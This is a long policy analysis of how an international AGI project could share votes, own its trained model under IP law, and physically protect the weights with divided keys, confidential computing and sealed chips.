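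The American share kept falling as other countries joined and used the system more. COMSAT (1978) reports that membership grew from eleven countries to more than a hundred by 1977. In 1996 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put Comsat's share at 19%, still the largest. The members did not have to vote on each reduction because the formula adjusted the shares every year.

An AI project could copy that formula only if it ran the model centrally and charged for access. It could then measure each partner's use as Intelsat measured satellite traffic. If partners ran their own copies, the project would have to trust their reports or monitor their chips. A formula based on use might also favour the United States for a long time, because the country has most of the world's AI compute and many of the companies that would be customers.

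### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts the structure of the early Intelsat to a project to develop artificial general intelligence. The research group published it in January 2026 as unfinished work that it did not plan to continue, and says many of the details are probably wrong. It is still unusually useful because it includes a draft treaty with specific percentages.

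The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be included because they are important to chip manufacturing. Taiwan makes most of the leading chips but would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. China would not be a founder either, since Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse. Other countries, the EU and large companies could buy shares.

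| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The other founders would average just under 1.9% each. Countries in good standing are those that have not trained very large models without the project's permission or attacked its members. They would receive their 10% for free, half divided equally between countries and half by population. If all the other shares sold at the same price, the United States would pay 52/90 of the cost, or about 58%.

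Votes would follow equity, except that companies and individuals would have none. A board of governors would include every country with more than 1% of the investment. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision that would need two thirds of the votes:

- which company to hire to develop the AI
- limits on the principles trained into the model, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to one country or person
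- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to transfer intellectual property to a private company
- whether to turn away a country that would pay and follow the rules
- whether a country outside the project is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving allies real influence over a few important questions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

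### What the votes allow

If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52 of the 100 votes, so nothing can pass without it. For a major decision it needs 66.7 votes, so it must find another 14.7. The other eight founders could just provide them, with 15 votes between them. Countries that had bought the 23% could also provide them, even if every other founder objected.

If companies buy the whole 23%, however, the United States can pass the two-thirds test alone. Those shares carry no votes, so the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. More generally, if *x*% of the shares have no vote, the American portion of the votes is 52/(100 − *x*), which reaches two thirds when *x* is 22.

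This might happen even if companies bought nothing. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares carry no votes either, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes and keep its two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points.

The voting status of the 10% is also unclear. Votes depend on equity, which suggests that countries in good standing could vote, but board seats depend on investment, and these countries would have invested nothing. If their shares carried no votes, the American position would be even stronger.

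The proposal also describes the voting rule in two ways. Its summary and main table require agreement from two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Two thirds of nine founders is six, so under the first version the United States would always need at least five other founders to agree.

| Who can vote | US share of votes | What the US needs under the draft treaty | What the US needs under the summary |
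|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: countries buy the 23% | 52% | 14.7 more votes from anyone | 14.7 more votes, and five other founders |
| Countries buy half of the 23%, companies half | 58.8% | 7 more votes from anyone | 7 more votes, and five other founders |
| Companies buy the 23%, or nobody does | 67.5% | Nothing | Five other founders |
| As above, and the 10% has no votes | 77.6% | Nothing | Five other founders |

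The difference is large in the last two rows. Under the draft treaty, the United States could publish the weights or hand the project's intellectual property to an American company even if all its partners voted against it. It could also amend the treaty over their objections, because the draft sets no other condition for amendments. Under the summary's rule, any four founders could block all of these decisions, even though four average founders would together own only 7.5% of the equity.

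In the explanation beside the rule, Forethought promises "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions, so the summary is probably closer to what it intended. But governments would sign the treaty, and restoring its missing clause would solve most of the problem. Intelsat's 1964 formula, which required the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more, would do the same. Because that threshold was measured from the largest member's share, that member could never reach it alone, whereas a fixed two-thirds threshold protects the others only while enough of them have votes.

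Neither version lets the partners enforce the rules against the United States. Enforcement is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, and the other members have at most 48%. If companies own the 23%, the other members have 25 of 77 votes, or 32.5%. The founders' consent is required in addition to the two-thirds vote, so eight founders could not act against the United States even if they agreed that it had broken the treaty.

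The partners could agree that a member accused of a breach loses its vote on that question. Even then, if companies held the 23%, the other eight founders would have only 15 of the remaining 25 votes (60%) and would need support from countries in good standing to reach two thirds. The proposal relies instead on physical safeguards against American defection, splitting the encrypted weights among the founders and giving them kill switches for the data centres.

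### The argument for an American majority

Forethought gives the United States 52% to make the project feasible, because the country leads in AI and is unlikely to join a project it does not control. If it stayed out, the American government or American companies would probably develop AI alone, and other countries would have even less influence. Deciding routine business by simple majority would also let the project move quickly.

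This is a serious argument, particularly after the June 2026 restrictions, when Washington cut off foreign users without asking its allies. A project that excluded the United States would also have trouble getting chips. But the restrictions also show why allies might not value their shares very highly. Under the proposal, Washington would have most of the votes, half of the data centres would be on its territory, and the other members could not use their votes to stop it from shutting them out. The allies' influence would come almost entirely from the list of major decisions, so the missing clause matters a great deal.

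The list is also weaker than Intelsat's in one respect. In 1964, Comsat needed other members' votes for budgets, user charges and all large contracts. The new list omits budgets and charges, and the only contract it includes is the one with the company that develops the AI. The United States alone could therefore decide how much the project spent and what members paid to use its models. More vetoes may mean more delay, as Forethought would presumably reply, but the early Intelsat had such a list and still achieved global coverage within five years.

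The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population, and Forethought also acknowledges that the arrangement is unjust to most people. It argues that a limited international project is still better than leaving one country to make all the decisions. Whether the project would improve on that depends on which version of the voting rule the partners adopted. One of the proposal's main aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the draft treaty could, at least on paper, give one country that control.

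The terms would be provisional, as Intelsat's were. Under the draft, definitive arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's members could accept a delay because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink and because the early decisions mostly concerned equipment. With AGI, the lead might grow, and Forethought recognises that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. The partners might also make the most important decisions, such as what the model should value and who could use it, before the renegotiation begins.

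Allies may be able to get better terms than these. In the 1960s the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised they did not have the technology. Today the United States depends on its allies for parts of the chip supply chain, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which no other firm can currently replace. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, much as the Europeans did with Intelsat. The coalition could reasonably ask for more than 15% of the equity, because Intelsat's members outside the United States started with 39% and had much less to bargain with.

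## Who owns the trained model

A share in a project is worth only as much as what the project owns, and the project's most valuable asset, the trained model, fits badly into existing property law. The drive that stores the model's weights is ordinary property, but the weights are information, and the law grants exclusive rights over information only in certain cases, most of which don't seem to cover weights.

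### What the law protects

Copyright covers what people create, but training sets a model's weights automatically. The American chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, therefore considers copyright in weights unlikely, though no US court had squarely decided the question by mid-2026. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, add that weights are probably functional, like a procedure, and American copyright excludes procedures, however valuable. The EU chapter of Chambers also calls copyright in weights doubtful. Britain has a special rule for computer-generated works, which might help a British partner, but the EU has no equivalent. Copyright does cover the code people write to run a model, but a thief could take the weights and write new code to run them.

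Patents also offer little protection for a trained model. American patent law does not treat a list of numbers as an invention. The European Patent Office classes AI models as mathematical methods, which can be patented only as part of a technical solution to a technical problem, such as processing images in a medical device. A project could patent a new training technique, but it would have to disclose enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the technique. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading developers rely mainly on trade secrets instead, to avoid giving away crucial technical information.

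The EU also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and rewards substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting a database's contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post from January 2024, argues that weights could qualify, because the EU's Court of Justice has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map. However, the court counts money spent on gathering existing material but not on creating new material, and training seems to create the weights. The post replies that training reorganises information already in the data. This is ingenious but rather a stretch, and the French law firm Dreyfus, in *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), concludes that a trained model is not a database in this sense. Even if the argument succeeded, the right would belong only to makers based in the EU, so a project body in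 Geneva or Montreal would not have it. The United States has no such right.

The remaining option is trade secrecy. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The American test is similar. Protection needs no registration and has no expiry date, but it does not stop others from developing the same thing independently or reverse-engineering it. Public disclosure generally ends the protection. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, suggests that secrecy can work particularly well when outsiders see only a model's outputs.

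If eight governments hold the weights as a shared secret and one keeps them on a poorly protected server, a leak that spreads widely enough would end protection for all eight. The founding agreement therefore has to impose the same precautions on every partner, such as encryption, tiered access and procedures for departing staff. Public bodies also have duties of openness. For example, people can request documents that EU institutions hold, but the institutions must generally refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires it.

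Contracts can fill some of the gaps. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes how AI companies already use contracts to control what their models learn. The companies give customers the outputs and reserve everything else, including improvements that came from the customers' own use. Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would always enforce terms that recreate copyright protection for material that copyright does not cover. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its terms of use. Their doubts mostly concern standard terms imposed on the public, so they should apply less to a treaty that governments negotiate with one another. But the treaty would not bind an outside company that obtained the weights from one of those governments.

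A model may also contain other people's property, because models sometimes memorise passages during training. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI, that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were reproductions. The ruling does not settle the law across the EU, but if other courts agree, ownership arrangements that involve more copies of the model will carry more risk. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work, anyone who downloads the model also copies the work. Sending weights to eight partners could then mean eight further infringements, which a project could avoid by running the model centrally.

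### The possible owners

Joint research agreements usually distinguish background intellectual property (IP), which a partner already owns or develops outside the project, from foreground IP, which the project itself creates. A trained model is foreground IP. The law gives its owner little automatically, so the founding agreement has to specify what each partner may do with the model. The table shows roughly what each ownership rule provides before the partners add their own terms.

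| Ownership rule | Who may adapt it | Who may sell or sublicense it | Who may use it for defence | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's body owns it | The body, and partners if their licences allow | The body, and partners if their licences allow | Whoever the body permits | The body |
| The partners co-own it | Each partner | Each partner, often after notice and payment | Each partner | Unclear unless the agreement says |
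| The contracted company owns it | The company, and states if their licences allow | The company | States, if their licences allow | The company |
| Each partner receives a copy | Each partner, within agreed limits | Only partners with permission | Each partner, unless the agreement forbids it | Nobody without the others' consent |
| The project publishes it | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Already public |
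| Partners share a base model and own their adaptations | Each partner | Each partner for its adaptation, but not for the base | Each partner, unless the base licence forbids it | All partners together for the base |

Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founders. They assume licensing for illustration, and suggest that the rights could be equal or depend on each member's contribution. Leaving the choice open is reasonable in a memo, but founders should decide before training ends. By then the partners will know what the model is worth, and whoever has the file will be in a much stronger position than the others.

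### Ownership by the project's body

ITER has the most developed version of this rule, set out in the intellectual property annex to its founding agreement, *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). The ITER Organization owns whatever it creates, including work by staff on loan from member governments. It must license this foreground IP to all seven members on equal terms. For fusion research, the licence is free and irrevocable, and members may sublicense within their own territory. For commercial use, members get terms at least as good as any outsider's, and ITER can revoke the licence only if the member breaks its contract.

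An AI project could copy most of this, but the division between research and commerce would be harder to maintain. A general-purpose model can summarise a medical paper and help plan an air strike with the same weights. Once a partner has a copy of those weights, the others would struggle to check that it was using them only for research. If the partner instead uses the model through the project's servers, the body can monitor that use and stop anything the licence forbids.

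Forethought's draft treaty also gives the models to the organisation. Member countries would get votes, a share of the profits, the right to buy advanced chips, and paid access to models that the organisation chose to offer, but no licence to adapt the models or run them on their own machines. Passing the intellectual property to a private company would be a major decision, which is a sensible precaution because such a transfer could strip the organisation of most of what its members had paid for. But the draft does not specify whether a long exclusive licence would count as a transfer, although its effect could be almost the same.

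The draft also leaves military use mostly open. Countries in good standing would receive a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty, but the draft has no general rule on whether a member's armed forces could use the models or which body would give permission.

### Co-ownership

Partners can become co-owners without meaning to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) established the research programme Horizon Europe, in which each participant normally owns the results it generates. According to a summary by NKFIH, Hungary's research funding office, participants become joint owners when they create something together and cannot separate their shares. ITER's annex has a similar test. A jointly trained model would almost certainly meet it, because nobody can identify which weights came from one country's chips or another's data.

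Unless they agree otherwise, joint owners of a result in Horizon Europe may each grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders after giving the other owners notice and fair compensation. The outsiders may not sublicense. A consortium clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Joint Ownership Clause in Contracts* sets the notice period at 45 days and lets each owner exploit the result itself without asking or paying anyone.

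These terms suit a patent on a turbine blade fairly well, because the other owners lose only some exclusivity when one of them grants a licence. But licensing a model can mean handing over the weights. One partner could give them to a foreign company after 45 days, and the others would be compensated but could not veto the transfer. The partners could instead require unanimous consent for any transfer of weights, though even the smallest partner could then block every one.

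EU grants also encourage participants to use and publicise their results. The European Science Foundation's *Guidelines for addressing intellectual property challenges* (2025) mention a duty to disseminate results swiftly. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department that advises Canadian participants, says they must use their results for up to four years after the project ends. If nobody has used a result within a year, they must look for interested users on an EU website, unless the funder agrees otherwise in writing. These rules suit most publicly funded science, but the partners would need an exemption if they decided a model was too dangerous to release.

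### Ownership by the contracted company

A leading AI company hired to train the model would probably ask to own it, because the result would depend on the company's methods. States would then hold licences. ITER allows this arrangement for fusion technology: contractors may own what they invent, provided the other members can get licences. Joint ownership is another option. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's contribution to ITER, has a template contract with a clause making the agency and its contractor joint owners of the intellectual property produced under the contract.

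If a company owns the model, the states have only the rights their licences grant. The licence might forbid defence work. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit most military applications. Under an ordinary improvement clause, if thousands of civil servants corrected the model's mistakes and the company used those corrections to train its successor, the company would own the improvement, and the states might have to pay for it. They could avoid this by negotiating a licence that covered later versions. They would also want terms for a takeover of the company and protection against its home government, which could still restrict access, as Washington did in June 2026.

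### A copy for each partner

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes two ways for a US-led project to give its partners access to the model. In the first, users in every participating country reach the model through a central interface, and the weights are not transferred. In the second, the project securely transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model for particular purposes and sell access within that country.

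Belfield leaves open whether partners should use the model through central access or hold local copies. Central access makes theft and misuse less likely, while local copies can respond faster and more efficiently. The June 2026 restrictions add a stronger argument for local copies, because a similar order could cut partners off from a central interface in the United States, while a copy already in Canada or Japan would keep running.

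The transfer route depends on inspections. Belfield compares it to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends it to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it. Inspectors would similarly check that licensed bodies had not passed on the model or given it dangerous abilities through further training. The comparison is weakest on copying, because inspectors can notice missing uranium, but a partner that copies its weights still has the originals. Who can make copies depends as much on technical controls as on law.

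### Publication

Publishing the weights avoids most disputes between partners, since anyone may then adapt the model, sell it or use it in a weapon. The project can attach conditions but may be unable to enforce them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, so they may be unenforceable if copyright does not cover weights. Many developers write their own licences for published models instead, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), but these face much the same problem. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta at first demanded the removal of unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested its demands.

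After publishing a model, the project can still keep its training data, methods and newer models secret. The larger problem is that countries that paid nothing receive the same weights as those that paid billions, which may make governments reluctant to fund the next model. As a compromise, the project could publish each model only after its successor is ready.

Partners who borrow ITER's wording could also accidentally allow publication. ITER must publish its scientific results or make them widely available, after allowing time to protect any inventions. Each member may also distribute the project's "information" for non-commercial purposes, and "information" includes documented data that does not count as intellectual property. The annex counts trade secrets as intellectual property only if their owner has kept them confidential. If a court found that the partners had been careless with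 their model's weights, the weights could lose that status, and any partner could arguably post them online. An AI agreement should therefore mention weights explicitly.

### A shared base with separate adaptations

The *Airbus for AI* proposal takes this approach with its national entities. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, Meta similarly owns the original model and users own their modifications. This arrangement appeals to governments that want a model suited to their own language and laws, and they would not need the other partners' approval for each change.

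An adapted model usually contains almost all of the base model. Further training adjusts the weights but still leaves a complete working model. If Portugal sold the weights of its Portuguese version, the buyer would effectively get the base model that everyone had paid for. Portugal could instead sell access to its version, or use an adaptation method that stores the changes in a small separate file and sell that file to customers who already had the base.

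The agreement would also have to cover distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model may contain none of the original's weights but still reproduce much of its ability. Henderson and Lemley say researchers have shown how to do this "with some ease" if they can use the original. Unless the definition of an adapted version includes distilled models, a partner could distil the base model and claim the result as entirely its own.

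### What partners bring with them

ITER's annex leaves background IP with its original owner. If a member supplies equipment with a patented component, for example, and ITER needs the patent to run or repair the machine, the member must license the patent without charge. The licence goes to the organisation and to every other member for publicly funded fusion research.

Trade secrets are treated differently. The ITER Organization receives a free licence to use them to build, operate and repair the facility, but the other members do not. The owner only has to make its best efforts to sell those members a licence, or equipment containing the secret, on terms as good as it offers anyone else. This difference would matter much more in an AI project, because most of what a developer could contribute, including datasets, training methods and existing weights, would be secret.

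ITER's compromise is fairly sensible for a dataset, because the project could train on the data without giving the other partners their own copies. The compromise works badly if a company contributes an existing model and the project trains it further. The new model would contain the old one, so a partner with rights only to the foreground IP might be unable to use the new model lawfully. Anyone contributing a starting model should have to license it for every use the partners expect to make of the finished one.

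Horizon Europe requires participants to disclose legal restrictions on their background before they sign the grant agreement, according to training material from TH2020. Managing IP's *The launch of Horizon Europe* explains that the European Commission also gets free access to results when it needs them for EU programmes or policies. Partners in an AI project might want to limit that right, since "policies" could cover a great deal.

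ITER keeps a central database in which national agencies and contractors declare their background and foreground IP. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes how specialists from each member meet annually to review it. An AI project would need to complete a similar register before training began, because the partners' contributions would be hard to separate afterwards.

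### Three partners and one sale

Suppose A, B and C pay 50%, 30% and 20% of a €1 billion project. C also supplies a private archive of engineering documents for training. Two years later, B adapts the model to design bridges and sells its version for €100 million. Assume that any royalty due is 10% of the price, or €10 million.

| Ownership rule | What B needs before selling | What B owes |
|---|---|---|
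| The project's body owns it | A commercial licence | €10 million to the body |
| The partners co-own it, on EU default terms | Notice to A and C if it licenses the weights | Fair compensation to A and C, but perhaps nothing if it sells only access |
| The contracted company owns it | The company's permission | Whatever the company charges |
| Each partner receives a copy | A right to sell, if the agreement grants one | Whatever the agreement sets |
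| The project publishes it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partners share a base and own their adaptations | Permission to include the base | A royalty on the base, if the agreement sets one |

If the body owns the model, it might keep the €10 million to pay for the next one, as ITER does with its royalties. If it instead divided the money by contribution, A would get €5 million, C €2 million and B €3 million, reducing B's net cost to €7 million.

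Under co-ownership, what B owes A and C depends on how it sells the model. If B keeps the weights and charges customers to use them, it could argue that B itself is exploiting the model and owes nothing. If B gives a customer the weights, it must compensate the others, but the standard clause does not set a rate. If they agreed on the same €10 million and divided it between A and C in proportion to what each paid, A would get 50/70, about €7.1 million, and C would get 20/70, about €2.9 million.

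Supplying the archive probably gives C no copyright share in the model because, as *Shadow Derivatives* argues, weights do not normally contain the expression in their training data. Any further payment for the archive depends on C's contract. If C licensed it only for research, B's sale might need C's consent, and C could demand a high price after the others had spent €800 million. If the licence covered every use, C could not object to the sale. C would also find it hard to withdraw the archive, because its influence is spread through the weights and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it.

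The partners should agree on this before training. They need to decide whether the archive counts towards C's 20% or earns a separate fee, and the data licence should last as long as any model trained on it. B should also test its version for memorised passages, because a customer might otherwise extract parts of the archive. C should guarantee that it obtained the documents lawfully. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and under American law a project could be liable for infringement even if it did not know that a partner's data was pirated.

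Suppose B's customer is an arms manufacturer in a country outside the project. Under ITER's annex, the members must unanimously adopt the rules for licensing foreground IP to companies from non-member countries. C could therefore have insisted on banning such sales when the partners wrote those rules, despite paying only a fifth of the costs. Under the EU's default terms, C could demand compensation but could not stop the sale.

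## Who physically controls the model weights

C's ban on arms sales would work only if B were unable to make the sale. If B has the weights on its own servers, it can hand them to the manufacturer and leave A and C to sue. It is just as bad if one partner runs the only usable copy, because the others then own something they can't use without its permission. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call the underlying difficulty the "copy problem". Whoever receives information controls what happens to it next, usually with no technical barrier to passing it on.

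The partners can keep the weights at one guarded site, give each partner a full copy, or encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves.

| Arrangement | What a thief must reach | Who can cut off a partner | Who can misuse the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guarded site | That site | The host state | The host state |
| A full copy for each partner | Any one of the copies | Nobody, if the partner has its own chips | Every partner |
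| Encrypted weights with a divided key | An encrypted copy and enough pieces of the key, or a machine running the model | Enough partners acting together, or the host of the machines | Possibly the host of the machines |

### One site or many copies

Belfield proposes putting the project's machines in the United States and having American national security agencies protect them. A single site needs only one set of guards and fewer administrators, and outsiders can more easily check that nobody is running a secret training run there. It also avoids the slowdown of training over long distances. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out.

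Even one site is hard to defend against a foreign intelligence service. RAND, an American research organisation, rates the protection of model weights on a scale from one to five. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no AI company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes level four or five, which could require windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones, and background checks that cover employees' finances and foreign relatives.

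Keeping secrets would be harder in a shared project than in a national one, because every partner would want its own scientists inside. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. But several of the other atomic spies were American, as Belfield points out, so excluding foreigners would not have solved the problem.

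The bigger weakness of a single site is that the host could cut off its partners, as Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026. Giving each partner its own copy of the weights removes that danger if the partner also has its own chips, but a thief then needs to break into only the weakest site. If each of nine sites independently had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The 2% is invented, and real sites would differ a lot, but each added site raises the risk. A partner could also leak its own copy deliberately, and the others might never find out which partner did it.

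### Dividing the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. The key is a number too large for anyone to guess. A typical key takes up 32 bytes, while a large model's weights take up terabytes, so the key is much easier to divide than the file. Every partner can then store an encrypted copy of the weights, which is useless to a thief without the key.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among a group, now known as threshold secret sharing. The group chooses how many members must cooperate to recover the key, and anyone with fewer shares than that learns nothing about it. This is better than simply cutting the key into pieces, because each piece would make the rest easier to guess, and losing one piece would mean losing the key.

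Suppose three partners want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They do all their arithmetic modulo 11, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. They pick a random slope, in this case 3, and draw the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Each partner receives the value at a different point:

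| Partner | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

They then erase the secret and the slope.

Two points determine a line, so any two partners can work back to its value at zero. From A to B, the value changes from 10 to 2 in one step, so the slope is −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. B and C find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. From A to C, the value changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, in two steps. The slope is therefore 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and going back one step from A's point again gives 7.

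From its own share, A knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The slope would be 10 if the secret were 0, and 6 if it were 4. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the partners picked the slope at random, so A's share makes no secret more likely than any other. A real system works the same way, with an enormous number in place of 11.

For a higher threshold, the partners use a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, and six points determine a curve whose equation goes up to x⁵. Forethought would require two thirds of the nine founding members to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Any six founders could decrypt them, and any four could prevent it by refusing, because only five shares would remain.

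| Shares needed, out of nine | Partners who can block | Shares the project can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The United States would have 52% of the equity under this proposal but only one of the nine shares of the weights. It would need five other founders to decrypt the weights, while six of the other eight could do so without it. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, those six could decrypt a stored copy and run it elsewhere, if they had enough chips. This would partly make up for the draft treaty's weak voting rule. But Forethought would divide the weights only "if technically feasible", and the draft treaty does not mention dividing them.

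The mathematical protection also depends on the people holding the shares acting independently. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of guarding the identities behind AI agents in China and finds that a divided key protects best against abuse. It adds that in practice the state would appoint the people who held the shares, so their independence would depend on institutions. The founders in Forethought's proposal are separate governments, which makes them more independent, but several of them rely on the United States for their defence, so it might be able to collect five more shares without much difficulty.

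### Decrypting the model to run it

Dividing the key protects the weights in storage, but a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy them from memory and then no longer needs anyone else's share of the key. The same problem arises earlier, during training, which produces unencrypted weights on the host's machines.

Cryptographic methods can compute on data without revealing it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer works directly on encrypted numbers. With secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its inputs secret. Bluemke and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption as very demanding even for simple tasks, and secure multi-party computation as requiring a lot of communication. Neither looks practical for running a frontier model yet.

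Confidential computing is much cheaper because it relies on the chip's design instead. The processor encrypts a protected area of memory with keys that the machine's operator never receives. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

The partners could combine this with a divided key. A server would load software that all of them had inspected, and the chip would attest that this software was running. Each partner would check the attestation and send its share of the key, encrypted, into the protected area. Once six shares had arrived, the software would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights without showing either to anyone. The program should require fresh approval regularly, perhaps every day, because otherwise a partner that changed its mind could not withdraw its approval until the machine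 restarted.

The slowdown from this protection has become fairly small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Running a model was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, but could be 30–40% slower with standard software. Training was 10–13% slower because the chips have to encrypt everything they send one another. At that rate, protecting the $1.1 billion training run that the Oxford memo projected for 2026 would cost somewhat more than $100 million. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result, but they describe their method in detail and report the bad configurations too.

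The technology is also advancing quickly. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described it as limited to one AI chip at a time, and the eight-chip results came out two months later. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, while a frontier training run uses thousands, and they did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between servers.

They also did not test security, where the evidence is much less encouraging. *TEE Anchor*, which proposes a partial remedy, describes two attacks disclosed in 2025 that both extracted secrets from protected memory. Fixing the underlying weakness requires new hardware. According to SecurityWeek, one of the attacks also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another low-cost attack on protected machines from Intel and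 AMD. On Intel's machines, the attack could also forge the attestation.

All three attacks require physical access to the server. Intel (2025) responded to the earlier research by repeating that its product was never meant to cover such attacks, and AMD takes the same position. The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) also treats sophisticated physical attacks as outside Nvidia's protection. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and other customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that tightly guarded data centres are safer because outsiders cannot reach the machines.

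That reassurance mostly disappears in a shared project, where the guards may work for the government that the other partners are worried about. A host state can take its time opening a server and can have a national laboratory help. Confidential computing is therefore useful against a dishonest administrator or a remote hacker, but the partners should not count on it to stop the host.

Another limit of attestation is that it checks what software a machine is running but not where the machine is, which matters when the partners are far away. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research in which a connection intended for a genuine server could end at a compromised one without the user noticing. A partner might then send its share to the wrong machine. One remedy is to time how long a chip takes to answer servers in known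 places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Until the hardware improves, the partners may have to rely heavily on people to protect the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, but argue that physical inspections can often make up for immature technology. The partners could station their own guards and engineers at every site and put cameras and seals on the servers. A host could still remove these safeguards by force, but it could not easily steal the weights in secret, and it would have to decide whether the model was worth an open break with its allies.

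### Sealed chips

A more ambitious answer is to build chips that resist tampering, even by their owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in or out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can also destroy the chip. The second processor can encrypt a model's weights before they leave, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. Either the chip's owner or a quorum of governments could set the rules.

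A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes the most attractive use for a shared project. One state would send a model to sealed chips in another state. The second state could then use the model privately, and the first could not take it back, but nobody could extract the weights or remove the safeguards. If this worked, each partner would be as independent as if it held a full copy, but could not leak the model.

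Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might have to install an approved update about every three months or stop working. Whoever approves the updates could then switch off a partner's copy of the model by withholding an update. The partners would have to choose between a copy that nobody can revoke and one whose security flaws they can be sure of fixing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests that a shared project would need sealed chips only for distributing its models and checking that nobody was training rival models elsewhere, not for its own training. That is true if the partners trust the state that hosts the training. Otherwise, they need protection most at the training site, because the unencrypted weights first exist there.

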